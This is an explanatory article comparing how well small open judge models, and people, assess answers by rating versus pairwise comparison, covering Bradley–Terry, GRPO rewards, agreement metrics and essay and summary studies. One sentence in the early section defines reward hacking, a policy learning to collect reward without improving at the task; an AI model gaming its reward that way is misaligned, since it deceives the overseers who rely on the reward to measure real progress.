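# Small open judge models: how reliable their comparisons and ratings are

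## What does a judge model do?

A judge model is a language model that assesses another model's answers. It receives a prompt, one or more answers to that prompt and instructions on what counts as a good answer, and it returns a score, a preference or a ranking. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Much of the early work relied on large commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. It is less clear how far much smaller models, which anyone can download and run, can replace them, and whether these smaller models are better at comparing answers than at rating them one at a time.

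Some tasks need no judge model because a program can check the final number in a maths problem against an answer key, or run tests on code. Essays, summaries and advice have no answer key. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text, and Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, note that these measures do poorly on open-ended tasks. A good answer gets a low score if its wording differs from the reference. Human experts can grade this kind of work, and *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives medical consultation and scientific question answering as tasks that typically require them, but experts are slow and expensive, so a judge model serves as a cheap substitute.

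Benchmarks were an early use of judge models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes a prompt that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider correctness and helpfulness, and many later judge prompts follow the same pattern. Developers also use judges to produce preference data. The judge picks the better of two answers, and another model learns from thousands of such choices. In best-of-n selection, a model writes several answers to one prompt and the judge picks the one to keep. The verdict can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model in training (the policy) writes answers and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned a high reward. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes judges as filling this role where no answer key exists. Wrong verdicts are more serious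 in training than in a benchmark, where they distort the rankings, because they change the model itself. The policy may learn to collect reward without getting better at the task, which is known as reward hacking.

### The three formats

Li and colleagues sort judges by the number of answers in the prompt. With one answer the judgment is pointwise, with two it is pairwise, and with more than two it is listwise. Suppose the question is "Why does ice float on water?" and there are three answers:

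- A: "Water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid and floats."
- B: "Ice is colder than water, and cold things rise."
- C: "Ice is less dense than water."

A competent judge might return the following.

| Format | What the judge receives | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise rating, scale 1 to 5 | The question and one answer, in three separate calls | A: 5; B: 1; C: 4 |
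| Pairwise comparison | The question and two answers, in three separate calls | A against B: A; A against C: A; B against C: C |
| Listwise ranking | The question and all three answers, in one call | A > C > B |

All three outputs put the answers in the same order here, but the ratings also show that C is nearly as good as A and that B is bad. The ranking shows only the order, and it would look the same if all three answers were excellent. Rating n answers takes n calls, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, which adds up to substantial compute in training.

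Each format has variants. A pairwise judge may have "tie" as a third option, or score both answers in one prompt. A pointwise judge may return yes or no on a list of criteria instead of one overall number. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common way to turn such a list into a reward, which is to divide the total weight of the criteria the answer meets by the total of the positive weights. If "mentions density" has weight 2 and "explains why ice is less dense" has weight 1, answer A scores 3/3, answer B scores 0 and answer C scores 2/3.

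In pairwise judging, judges sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the prompt (position bias), so researchers often run each pair twice, with the order swapped. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) do this throughout their tests in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*.

### Reading the verdict

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A verdict can therefore be read either by taking the label the model writes, such as "4", or by averaging all the possible labels at that point, weighted by their probabilities.

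A judge that rates answers on a scale of 1 to 5 can give two answers the same written score even when its probabilities favor one of them. For example, it might assign the first answer probabilities of 0.40 for "3", 0.35 for "4" and 0.25 for "5", and the second answer 0.30 for "2", 0.60 for "3" and 0.10 for "4". The most probable label is "3" for both, so the written scores tie. But the expected score, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities, is 3.85 for the first answer and 2.80 for the second.

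The same method works for comparisons. If the label for answer A has probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second, the average is 0.7 in favour of A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared averaging with taking the top label, using GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When an experiment compares judging formats, a pointwise judge can therefore look worse than it is if the experimenter reads only the written score.

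Some judges, called reasoning judges, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The label then depends on that reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities tend to concentrate on one label, so averaging over them recovers less information.

### From comparisons to a single strength

Pairwise verdicts do not give each answer a number, and many uses need one. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer i a strength s_i and sets

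P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

If answer A has strength 2 and answer C has strength 1, the gap is 1 and A should win 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predictions. To fit the model, one finds the strengths that make the outcomes of many comparisons most probable.

The formula assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is stronger than C and C is stronger than B, then A is stronger than B. A judge that prefers A to C, C to B and B to A has produced a cycle, which no set of strengths can reproduce. The fit will still assign a strength to each, but those strengths won't show the cycle.

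Reward models, which are closely related to judge models, also use Bradley–Terry. A reward model outputs one number per answer rather than a written verdict. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, which uses pairs of answers with one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The model learns to give the chosen answer the higher number. The penalty on each pair is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r is the number the model gives an answer. The penalty is about 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Although it learns from comparisons, a reward model works pointwise after training, scoring each answer on its own.

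### How a verdict becomes a reward

Many recent experiments with judges in training use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect on a given prompt. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. *DAPO* (2025) writes out the resulting advantage of each answer:

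advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a judge gives four answers the scores 1, 3, 4 and 4. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. Training makes the last two answers more probable and the first one less probable. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep the changes small.

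If a judge scores every answer one point too high, it does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean score removes the extra point. But a judge that gives every answer the same score is useless for training, even if that score is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that, for rewards in general, a group's contribution to learning shrinks toward zero when most of its answers get the same score, even if many of them are wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 (−0.58 three times and 1.73 once), so if the extra 0.1 is noise, it affects the policy as much as a real four-point difference would.

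GRPO therefore requires only the order of the answers to one prompt and the gaps between their scores, not their absolute grades. This is one reason to consider comparisons as a source of reward.

### How researchers test a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust more, which come from people or from tasks with a checkable answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, and a large set of answers to maths, coding and other problems that a program can mark right or wrong.

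The simplest measure is accuracy on labelled pairs, the share of pairs where the judge picks the answer the label favours. Guessing gets 50%, so a judge that scores 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Malik and colleagues use one good answer and three bad ones for most of their benchmark, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. A pointwise judge can also be tested on pairs. It rates each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as its choice. Wang and colleagues award half a point for a tie.

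Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. Spearman's version runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It suits a judge whose job is to order many answers or systems, but it can be high even when the judge picks the wrong winner. If a judge orders four answers correctly except that it swaps the top two, Spearman's correlation is still 0.8. Precision at rank one, also called top-1 accuracy, reveals this mistake because it measures the share of prompts on which the judge's first choice is the best answer.

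*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can do well on one measure and poorly on another. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Across the whole set, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge's top choice was the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge can detect this without being able to tell which of four answers is best. GPT-5 is a large commercial model, so the gap is not limited to small judges.

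Raw agreement misleads in a different way when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose a judge and a human each mark 90 of 100 answers as acceptable and 10 as faulty, and they agree on 84. Two raters who assigned those labels at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is only 0.11. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is usually smaller in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Kappa can also be too low. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports values near or below zero for judges that agreed with humans on nearly everything, because violations were very rare.

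Kappa also reveals when a judge ranks answers well but uses the scale differently from people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a judge that consistently scores 0.3 points below the human raters, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. That offset would cancel out under GRPO, but in a pass-or-fail check the judge would fail some answers that people would pass.

The last common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a judge that scores answers, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two correct answers score 5 and 3 and two wrong ones score 4 and 2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. As with accuracy on pairs, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The advantage of AUROC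 is that it doesn't require choosing a passing score in advance.

All of these are indirect measures when the judge is meant for training. Frick and colleagues say the "ultimate test" of a reward model is the quality of the model trained with it, but they use cheaper measures because a full training run for every candidate reward model costs too much.

### What "small" and "open" mean

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) defines small judges as those with at most 14 billion parameters and tests 16 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion. Models of this size can run on a single graphics processor. A model is "open" if its developer has released the parameters, also called weights, for download, though the training data may not be public.

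The most obvious attraction of a small open judge is cost. Providers of commercial models charge for each prompt the model reads and each verdict it writes, and Laddha and colleagues see this cost becoming a bottleneck above roughly 10,000 answers. Reinforcement learning quickly passes that figure, since 10,000 prompts with eight answers each need 80,000 ratings. A small open judge has no fee per verdict, though it still needs hardware and electricity.

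Privacy can matter more than price. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long expert documents, names healthcare, law and education as fields where sending text to an outside server is a concern. *From Text to Voice* (2026) tested judges from Alibaba's open Qwen3 model family as an option for organisations that cannot send customer data to a closed service.

The provider of a closed model can also update it without notice, after which new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. An update in the middle of a training run would change what the policy gets rewarded for. Downloaded weights don't change, so a second team can repeat the experiment years later with the same judge.

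## Is comparing easier than rating for people, and why?

People usually make fewer mistakes when they compare two things than when they rate each one separately, and they work faster. The size of the advantage varies a lot between tasks, and a comparison gives less information than a rating. The usual explanation is that some errors affect both items equally and cancel out when a person compares them.

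### Thurstone's law

Early experimental psychologists asked people which of two weights was heavier or which of two greys was darker. In 1927 Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* extended the method to qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. People who judge the same pair several times don't always give the same verdict. Thurstone therefore assumed that each item makes a typical impression S, and that the impression on any one occasion varies around S with standard deviation σ. The judge picks whichever item makes the better impression on that occasion.

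The difference between the two impressions has the standard deviation

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where r is the correlation between the two errors. The probability that item 1 wins is

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose both σs are 1 and item 1 is better by 0.5. If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the standard deviation of the difference is 1.41 and the better item wins about 64% of the time. If r = 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.63 and the better item wins about 79% of the time.

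Judging side by side may raise r because the judge applies the same momentary standard to both items. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees a little more merit than usual in both samples. Suppose a teacher's errors have a variance of 1, with 0.8 from mood and 0.2 from the particular essay. When the teacher compares two essays side by side, the mood cancels and the error in the difference has a variance of only 0.4. When the teacher rates one essay on Monday and the other on Thursday, the two moods are unrelated and don't cancel, so the variance is 2. Constant strictness cancels even between separate ratings, as long as the same teacher gives both.

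The formula doesn't show that r is high. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse. Contrast makes r negative, and with r = −0.5 the better item in the example would win only 61% of the time. Thurstone thought contrast was slight for complex things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and set r to zero for them. The simplest version of the law, called Case V, also gives every item the same σ. It is nearly identical to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses a slightly different curve. The versions in common use therefore assume that no errors cancel, and only experiments can show how much comparing helps.

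An early experiment showed that the judging format affects the resulting scale. In *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* (1930), Hevner had 370 people judge the same 20 handwriting samples in three ways: by comparing all 190 pairs, by ranking them, and by sorting them, as part of a set of 72, into 11 piles from best to worst. The scales from pairs and from ranking matched almost perfectly once one was multiplied by a constant. The scale from piles spaced the samples differently, so the gap between the same two samples could be large on one scale and small on another. Handwriting has no true score, so the experiment can't show which scale was right.

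### Seven tasks with known errors

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran a more direct test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They recruited 100 people for each of seven tasks, which included estimating how much of a box a circle fills, guessing ages from photographs and rating advertising taglines. They randomly assigned each participant either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number.

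To compare the formats fairly, the researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons and counted each tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct score, so for those two tasks "error" means how often participants disagreed with each other.

In the 2014 paper, participants got 6% of the circle comparisons wrong when they compared directly and 18% when they gave numbers. The error rates were 17% and 46% for distances between cities, and 29% and 31% for taglines. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the work, gives different figures for several tasks.

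| Task | Error in 2014 paper, comparing / rating | Error in 2015 paper, comparing / rating | Median time in 2015 paper, comparing / rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Misspelled words | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
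| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

In the revised figures, comparing still has the lower error on six of the seven tasks, but its lead exceeds four points only for circles and piano notes. Its large lead for distances has shrunk to three points. Rating does slightly better for taglines, the task most like judging a piece of writing.

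Comparing was faster than rating on every task. But the times cover a whole task, and the comparison version presented the questions in pairs, so some participants may have had fewer answers to give.

### Why ordering the scores afterwards doesn't help

In theory, ratings should always be at least as informative as comparisons. Anyone with two scores can tell which is higher, and no calculation on data can add information to it (a result called the data processing inequality). So it seems that a researcher should collect scores and derive comparisons from them later.

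Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by silently scoring each and subtracting, which this argument assumes they do. Someone who sees two circles side by side can tell which is larger without putting a percentage on either, but if asked for percentages, the same person may write 30% for the smaller circle and, a minute later, 25% for the larger one. The person makes the mistake when turning an impression into a number, and sorting the numbers afterwards doesn't correct it. Rounding can also hide the order, since two circles that both get 30% stay tied. A judge model's token probabilities can sometimes break such a tie, but a person's written score has no accompanying probabilities.

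### How much less noise does comparing need?

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A rating on a scale with 100 values can carry up to 6.6 bits. Comparing is therefore better only when its noise is low enough to make up for the smaller amount of information.

Shah and colleagues put the trade-off into a theorem. There are d items and a budget of n judgments, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. The error in a rating has standard deviation σ_c, and the error in a judged difference has standard deviation σ_o. With n/d ratings per item, the average squared error per item is

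d σ_c² / n.

For comparisons under Thurstone's model, the theorem gives only a range for the smallest error that any method can guarantee:

0.0008 κ · d σ_o² / n ≤ error ≤ (5 / κ²) · d σ_o² / n.

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), and B is the furthest any item's quality can be from the average. The factor d/n appears on both sides and cancels, so the better format depends on the two noise levels and the spread of quality. The number of items and the number of judgments don't matter, as long as n is large enough.

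Comparing is certain to be better than rating if 5σ_o²/κ² is smaller than σ_c². Since κ can't exceed 1/4, this requires σ_c² to be at least 80 times σ_o². Rating is certain to be better only if σ_o² is at least 5,000 times σ_c². Almost every real case lies between these limits, and Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work.

For a large set of items that are all close in quality, a standard approximation is that a verdict on a pair contains about 64% (2/π) of the information in a numerical difference with the same noise. For an equal number of judgments, comparing is then more accurate than rating if the noise variance of a comparison, σ_o², is below about 1.27 times that of a rating, σ_c². The difference between two ratings with unrelated errors has a variance of 2σ_c², so judging side by side has to cancel more than a third of that variance, which in Thurstone's formula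 means an r above 0.36. If a comparison takes twice as long as a rating and time is the limit, r has to exceed 0.68. Rating may therefore be the better use of limited time even when comparing is more accurate per judgment.

The error also depends on which pairs judges compare. In the 2015 paper, the total squared error grows in proportion to d²/n when judges compare all pairs or compare every item with one fixed item (an anchor). If they compare the items only in a chain, each with the next, the error can grow at least as fast as d³/n. The two ends of a long chain are linked only through the items between them, so errors add up along the chain.

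Shah and colleagues also combined several people's answers. They repeatedly drew five participants from each format and estimated the true values for three of the tasks. The estimates from comparisons were closer to the truth for distances (a squared error of 0.168 against 0.330 for ratings) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and the two formats were about equally accurate for misspelled words (0.358 against 0.350). The order from comparisons was more accurate on all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). For distances, tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with ratings.

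The rating figure for distances, 0.085, is suspiciously low. If individual participants put only 20% of pairs in the wrong order, as in the revised table, five of them together should do far better. A few wild guesses could have distorted the averages, but 0.085 fits the original 46% much better than the revised 20%.

### Crowdworkers grading short answers

Judging a written answer is closer to what judge models do. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement* (Henkel and Hills, 2023) describes a study in which about 40 people recruited online assessed answers to reading comprehension questions. One group saw a passage, a question and a single answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The other group saw two answers and decided which was more correct. Accuracy was 73% for single answers and 86% for pairs. Agreement between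 raters was also higher for pairs, at 0.80 compared with 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works for any number of raters.

Every pair contained one right answer and one wrong answer, which makes comparing easier than rating. A rater who is sure that one answer is wrong can pick the other without understanding it. By Thurstone's formula, raters who are right about single answers 73% of the time, with no leaning towards "correct" or "incorrect", should be right on about 81% of such pairs even with r = 0. On this estimate, roughly eight of the 13 points come from having two answers, which leaves about five for any real improvement in judgment. The comparison also can't show that both answers are wrong.

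In a second experiment, about 250 people judged how expressively children read aloud. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.70 when they placed each recording in one of two categories and 0.78 when they compared two recordings. Henkel and Hills had no correct scores for this task, so the experiment shows higher agreement for comparisons but not whether they were more accurate. They note that assignment to the groups wasn't fully random.

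### Lawyers and language models on the same documents

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparing and rating on long professional documents. The researchers took 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or finding weaknesses in a motion, from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, they prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents of excellent, good and intermediate quality. They then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

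The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with a rubric (a list of criteria that add or subtract points) or compared the three possible pairs. They made 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. The lawyers preferred the document from the higher quality level in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

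The gap was much larger after the researchers combined all the judgments on each task. The average Spearman correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Each task had about 17 comparisons for every pair of quality levels, enough for a modest advantage in each comparison to produce the right order most of the time. Averaging more rubric scores doesn't help if the rubric measures something other than the intended quality. A single comparison was still wrong a third of the time, which matters in reinforcement learning if the reward for an answer depends on only one or two comparisons.

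Yang and colleagues then had eight language models, none of them a small open judge, both compare documents and score them with rubrics. All eight did better when comparing. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-quality document 89% of the time in comparisons and 47% of the time with rubrics, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 60% and 43% of the time. Better documents earned more positive points from GPT-5.4 but lost even more for supposed faults, which made its rubric scores worse than guessing.

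These results depend partly on the rubrics. Many criteria didn't separate the quality levels. About three quarters of the time, the lawyers gave two documents of different quality the same number of points on a given criterion. The study compares preferences with checklists, and a different rubric or a single overall grade, such as a score from 1 to 10, might have done better.

Length is a more serious problem. The better document was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after Claude rewrote the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers preferred the excellent document 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards. If length helps the longer document as much as it hurts the shorter one, it accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The remaining 7.0 points have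 a wide margin of error, from 0.7 to 13.2.

This may not all be bias, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and the rewritten documents may have improved in substance as they grew. But the lawyers would have done better than 66.9% in the original comparisons by always choosing the longer document, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that comparing made them better at recognising legal quality.

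### Objections from education

Education researchers have argued about the same question for years under the name "comparative judgment". Teachers or examiners compare pairs of student essays, and a statistical model turns the results into a scale that can replace marks. Supporters often point to its high reliability, meaning that other judges would produce much the same order. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, when 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays.

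Part of that figure may come from the way the software chose the pairs. Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to pick the next pair, usually two essays that seem close in quality. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other essays that have high estimates, and seldom with the weaker ones that might bring its estimate back down. Chance can therefore spread the estimates out, and the reliability coefficient counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. Kimbell (2022), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, is sympathetic to the method but accepts that investigations found a problem in its adaptive component. This problem doesn't affect the experiments with crowdworkers and lawyers, which didn't use adaptive pairing.

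Each essay also gets more readings in comparative judgment than in ordinary marking, where one or two examiners read it. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, used 150 school essays that examiners had both compared and marked several times. They applied the same kind of statistical model to the marks and concluded that the model explains much of the apparent advantage of comparing. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of the model, and reliability or validity suffered in only about a fifth of cases. The statistics therefore seem to matter less than Benton and Gallacher suggest, though this doesn't rule out the extra readings as an explanation. A fair test would give both formats the same number of readings and equally good statistics.

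Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, question the psychology behind the method. Its supporters often cite Thurstone, but he worked with things people can take in almost at once, such as short statements and handwriting. A judge comparing two long essays has to remember the first after finishing the second, and may fall back on a private standard of what a good essay looks like. Then the comparison is really two ratings, and there is less reason to expect a shared error to cancel.

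Supporters also cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who argued that all judgments are comparisons, even when the other item is only a memory. But Kelly and colleagues point out that Laming thought people were poor at both comparing and rating. He thought that comparisons give little more than a rough order, and that people who lack firm grounds for a decision are easily swayed by irrelevant suggestions. He concluded that exams should stick to questions that examiners can mark objectively.

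Kelly and colleagues also reject the idea that comparisons are valid simply because experts make them. In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) agree that this would be a weak basis for changing exams, but reply that they never relied on it. They cite studies that tested the method against other measures, and report that scores from comparisons correlated positively, and often highly, with conventional marks in mathematics and science.

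Judges still need to know the subject to compare work reliably. In the same studies, when postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 compared mathematical work, their verdicts were unreliable and agreed only modestly with those of mathematicians. Judges may also reward the wrong quality. In a study of primary school mathematics, pupils with better writing skills also got higher scores from comparisons, so the judges may have rewarded good writing as well as good mathematics. As with the lawyers and length, more consistent verdicts can partly reflect something other than the intended quality.

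### Why machine translation went back to scores

Researchers in machine translation moved the other way, from comparisons to ratings. For years, judges at WMT, the field's main annual evaluation, ranked several systems' translations of the same sentence. In 2017 the organisers replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which a judge rates one translation at a time from 0 to 100. They then rescaled each judge's ratings to the same average and spread, which removes much of the difference between strict and lenient judges without comparisons. Rescaling can't remove changes in one judge's standard from hour to hour, but those matter less when scoring a whole system, because they largely average out over many sentences.

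## Do small models compare better than they rate?

A small model is usually better at comparing than at rating. Some experiments found very large gaps, but crude rating methods caused much of the difference. With more careful ratings, the gap shrinks to a few points in some tests, and a few models rate better than they compare.

### Summaries, podcasts and conversations

*LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) tested four open models from Google's FlanT5 family, with 0.22 to 11 billion parameters, and two open Llama 2 chat models from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion. The main test used 100 passages, each with 16 machine-written summaries that people had already scored for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

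Each model rated summaries by giving each one a score from 1 to 10. For comparisons, the researchers gave the model two summaries and read off the probability it assigned to each label. Each model compared every pair in both orders, which takes 240 comparisons per passage. A summary's final score was its share of wins.

When the models rated, Spearman's correlation with the human scores was below 0.2 for every model and every quality. When they compared, most models with at least 3 billion parameters reached 0.3 to 0.5. FlanT5-3B did about as well by comparing as OpenAI's much larger ChatGPT did by rating.

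The ratings were at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers drew each written score at random from the model's probabilities, so a model that favoured "7" would sometimes write "5". The comparisons used the probabilities directly. Liusie and colleagues also tried a better rating method, G-Eval, which gives the model more detailed instructions and uses the expected score instead of a randomly drawn one. The table shows each model's correlation, averaged over the four qualities.

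| Model | Written score | Expected score, detailed instructions | Comparing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlanT5, 0.77 billion | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| FlanT5, 3 billion | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| FlanT5, 11 billion | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Using expected scores as ratings closed the whole gap between rating and comparing for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and most of it for the 13-billion one. On coherence, the 13-billion model did better with expected scores (0.53) than with comparisons (0.41). The FlanT5 models still did clearly better when comparing. The table leaves out the smallest model because the paper reports the same four figures for it in both formats, which looks like a copying error.

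Comparing also gave each summary 30 judgments instead of one, which could explain some of its advantage. Education researchers have raised the same objection to comparative judgment, but the extra judgments seem to have mattered little here. When FlanT5-3B judged coherence with only two summaries to rank, it put 68.0% of pairs in the same order as people did. A ranking based on all 16 summaries matched people's order for 70.9% of pairs.

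Results for conversations were similar to those for summaries. FlanT5-11B's correlations were 0.04 to 0.24 when it rated replies and 0.42 to 0.55 when it compared them.

Noisy ratings can be good enough when they are averaged over many examples. In a test on podcast summaries, Llama 2 7B's ratings of summaries of the same podcast had a correlation of only 0.03, against 0.37 for its comparisons. Averaging its scores over 179 podcasts to rank the systems that wrote the summaries raised both correlations to 0.88. The errors in the ratings had largely averaged out, as they do when translation researchers score whole systems. In reinforcement learning, the judge has to order several answers to one prompt, so the correlation within a podcast is more relevant.

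Comparing failed for the smaller models on one task, which was to judge whether a sentence expressed the same facts as a list of structured data, such as an object, a relation and a subject. FlanT5-3B's correlation fell from 0.39 when rating to 0.13 when comparing, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 0.17 to −0.05. FlanT5-3B picked the first sentence in 85% to 89% of comparisons. When each pair is run in both orders, this bias gives each sentence one win and one loss in most pairs, which leaves little to rank them by. The two largest models could do the task, and comparing raised FlanT5-11B's correlation from 0.21 to 0.52 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.06 to 0.54.

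### Essays

The largest gap comes from essay marking. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) tested three small open models and two commercial ones on essays by American school students and English learners. The learners' essays came from the TOEFL exam, and human markers had graded them low, medium or high.

The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered grades. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so confusing "low" with "high" counts four times as much as confusing "low" with "medium". On the TOEFL essays, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.021 when it gave each essay a single grade and 0.633 when it compared essays.

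Judging by those two figures, the model could hardly rate at all, but the researchers also tested a better method. The model scores several traits of an essay separately, and a program combines the scores. GPT-4o wrote the marking guide for each trait. The table gives kappa first and Spearman's correlation second, both averaged over eight essay topics.

| Judge, TOEFL essays | Single grade | Trait by trait | Comparing |
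| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.170 / 0.193 | 0.373 / 0.604 | 0.608 / 0.656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021 / 0.012 | 0.356 / 0.653 | 0.633 / 0.712 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.133 / 0.148 | 0.594 / 0.669 | 0.536 / 0.579 |
| GPT-4o | 0.238 / 0.285 | 0.532 / 0.695 | 0.645 / 0.730 |

When Llama-3.1-8B rated the essays trait by trait, it ordered them nearly as well as when it compared them (0.653 against 0.712). The gap in kappa stayed wide because kappa also falls when a judge uses the grades differently from people. Mistral-7B did better at rating than at comparing on both measures, and it changed its verdict in 51% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the two essays. Even GPT-4o did badly with single grades, so the small models' poor results with them were partly due to the method.

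Comparing had a clearer advantage over rating on the school essays, where the three open models reached rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.73 by comparing essays, 0.45 to 0.57 by rating traits, and 0.16 to 0.49 by giving single grades.

The figures for comparing include help from a second model, however. The researchers had the judge compare 5,000 pairs of essays in both orders, and counted a pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. They then trained a small neural network, RankNet, to predict the verdicts from the text of the essays. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit uses only the outcomes of the comparisons. RankNet uses the same formula, but calculates each essay's score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the essay's content and style. Similar essays therefore tend to get similar scores, which can correct some of the judge's mistakes. With GPT-4o as the judge, RankNet did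 better than a Bradley–Terry fit at every number of comparisons from 50 to 10,000. The ratings had no such correction, although one could train the same kind of network on them.

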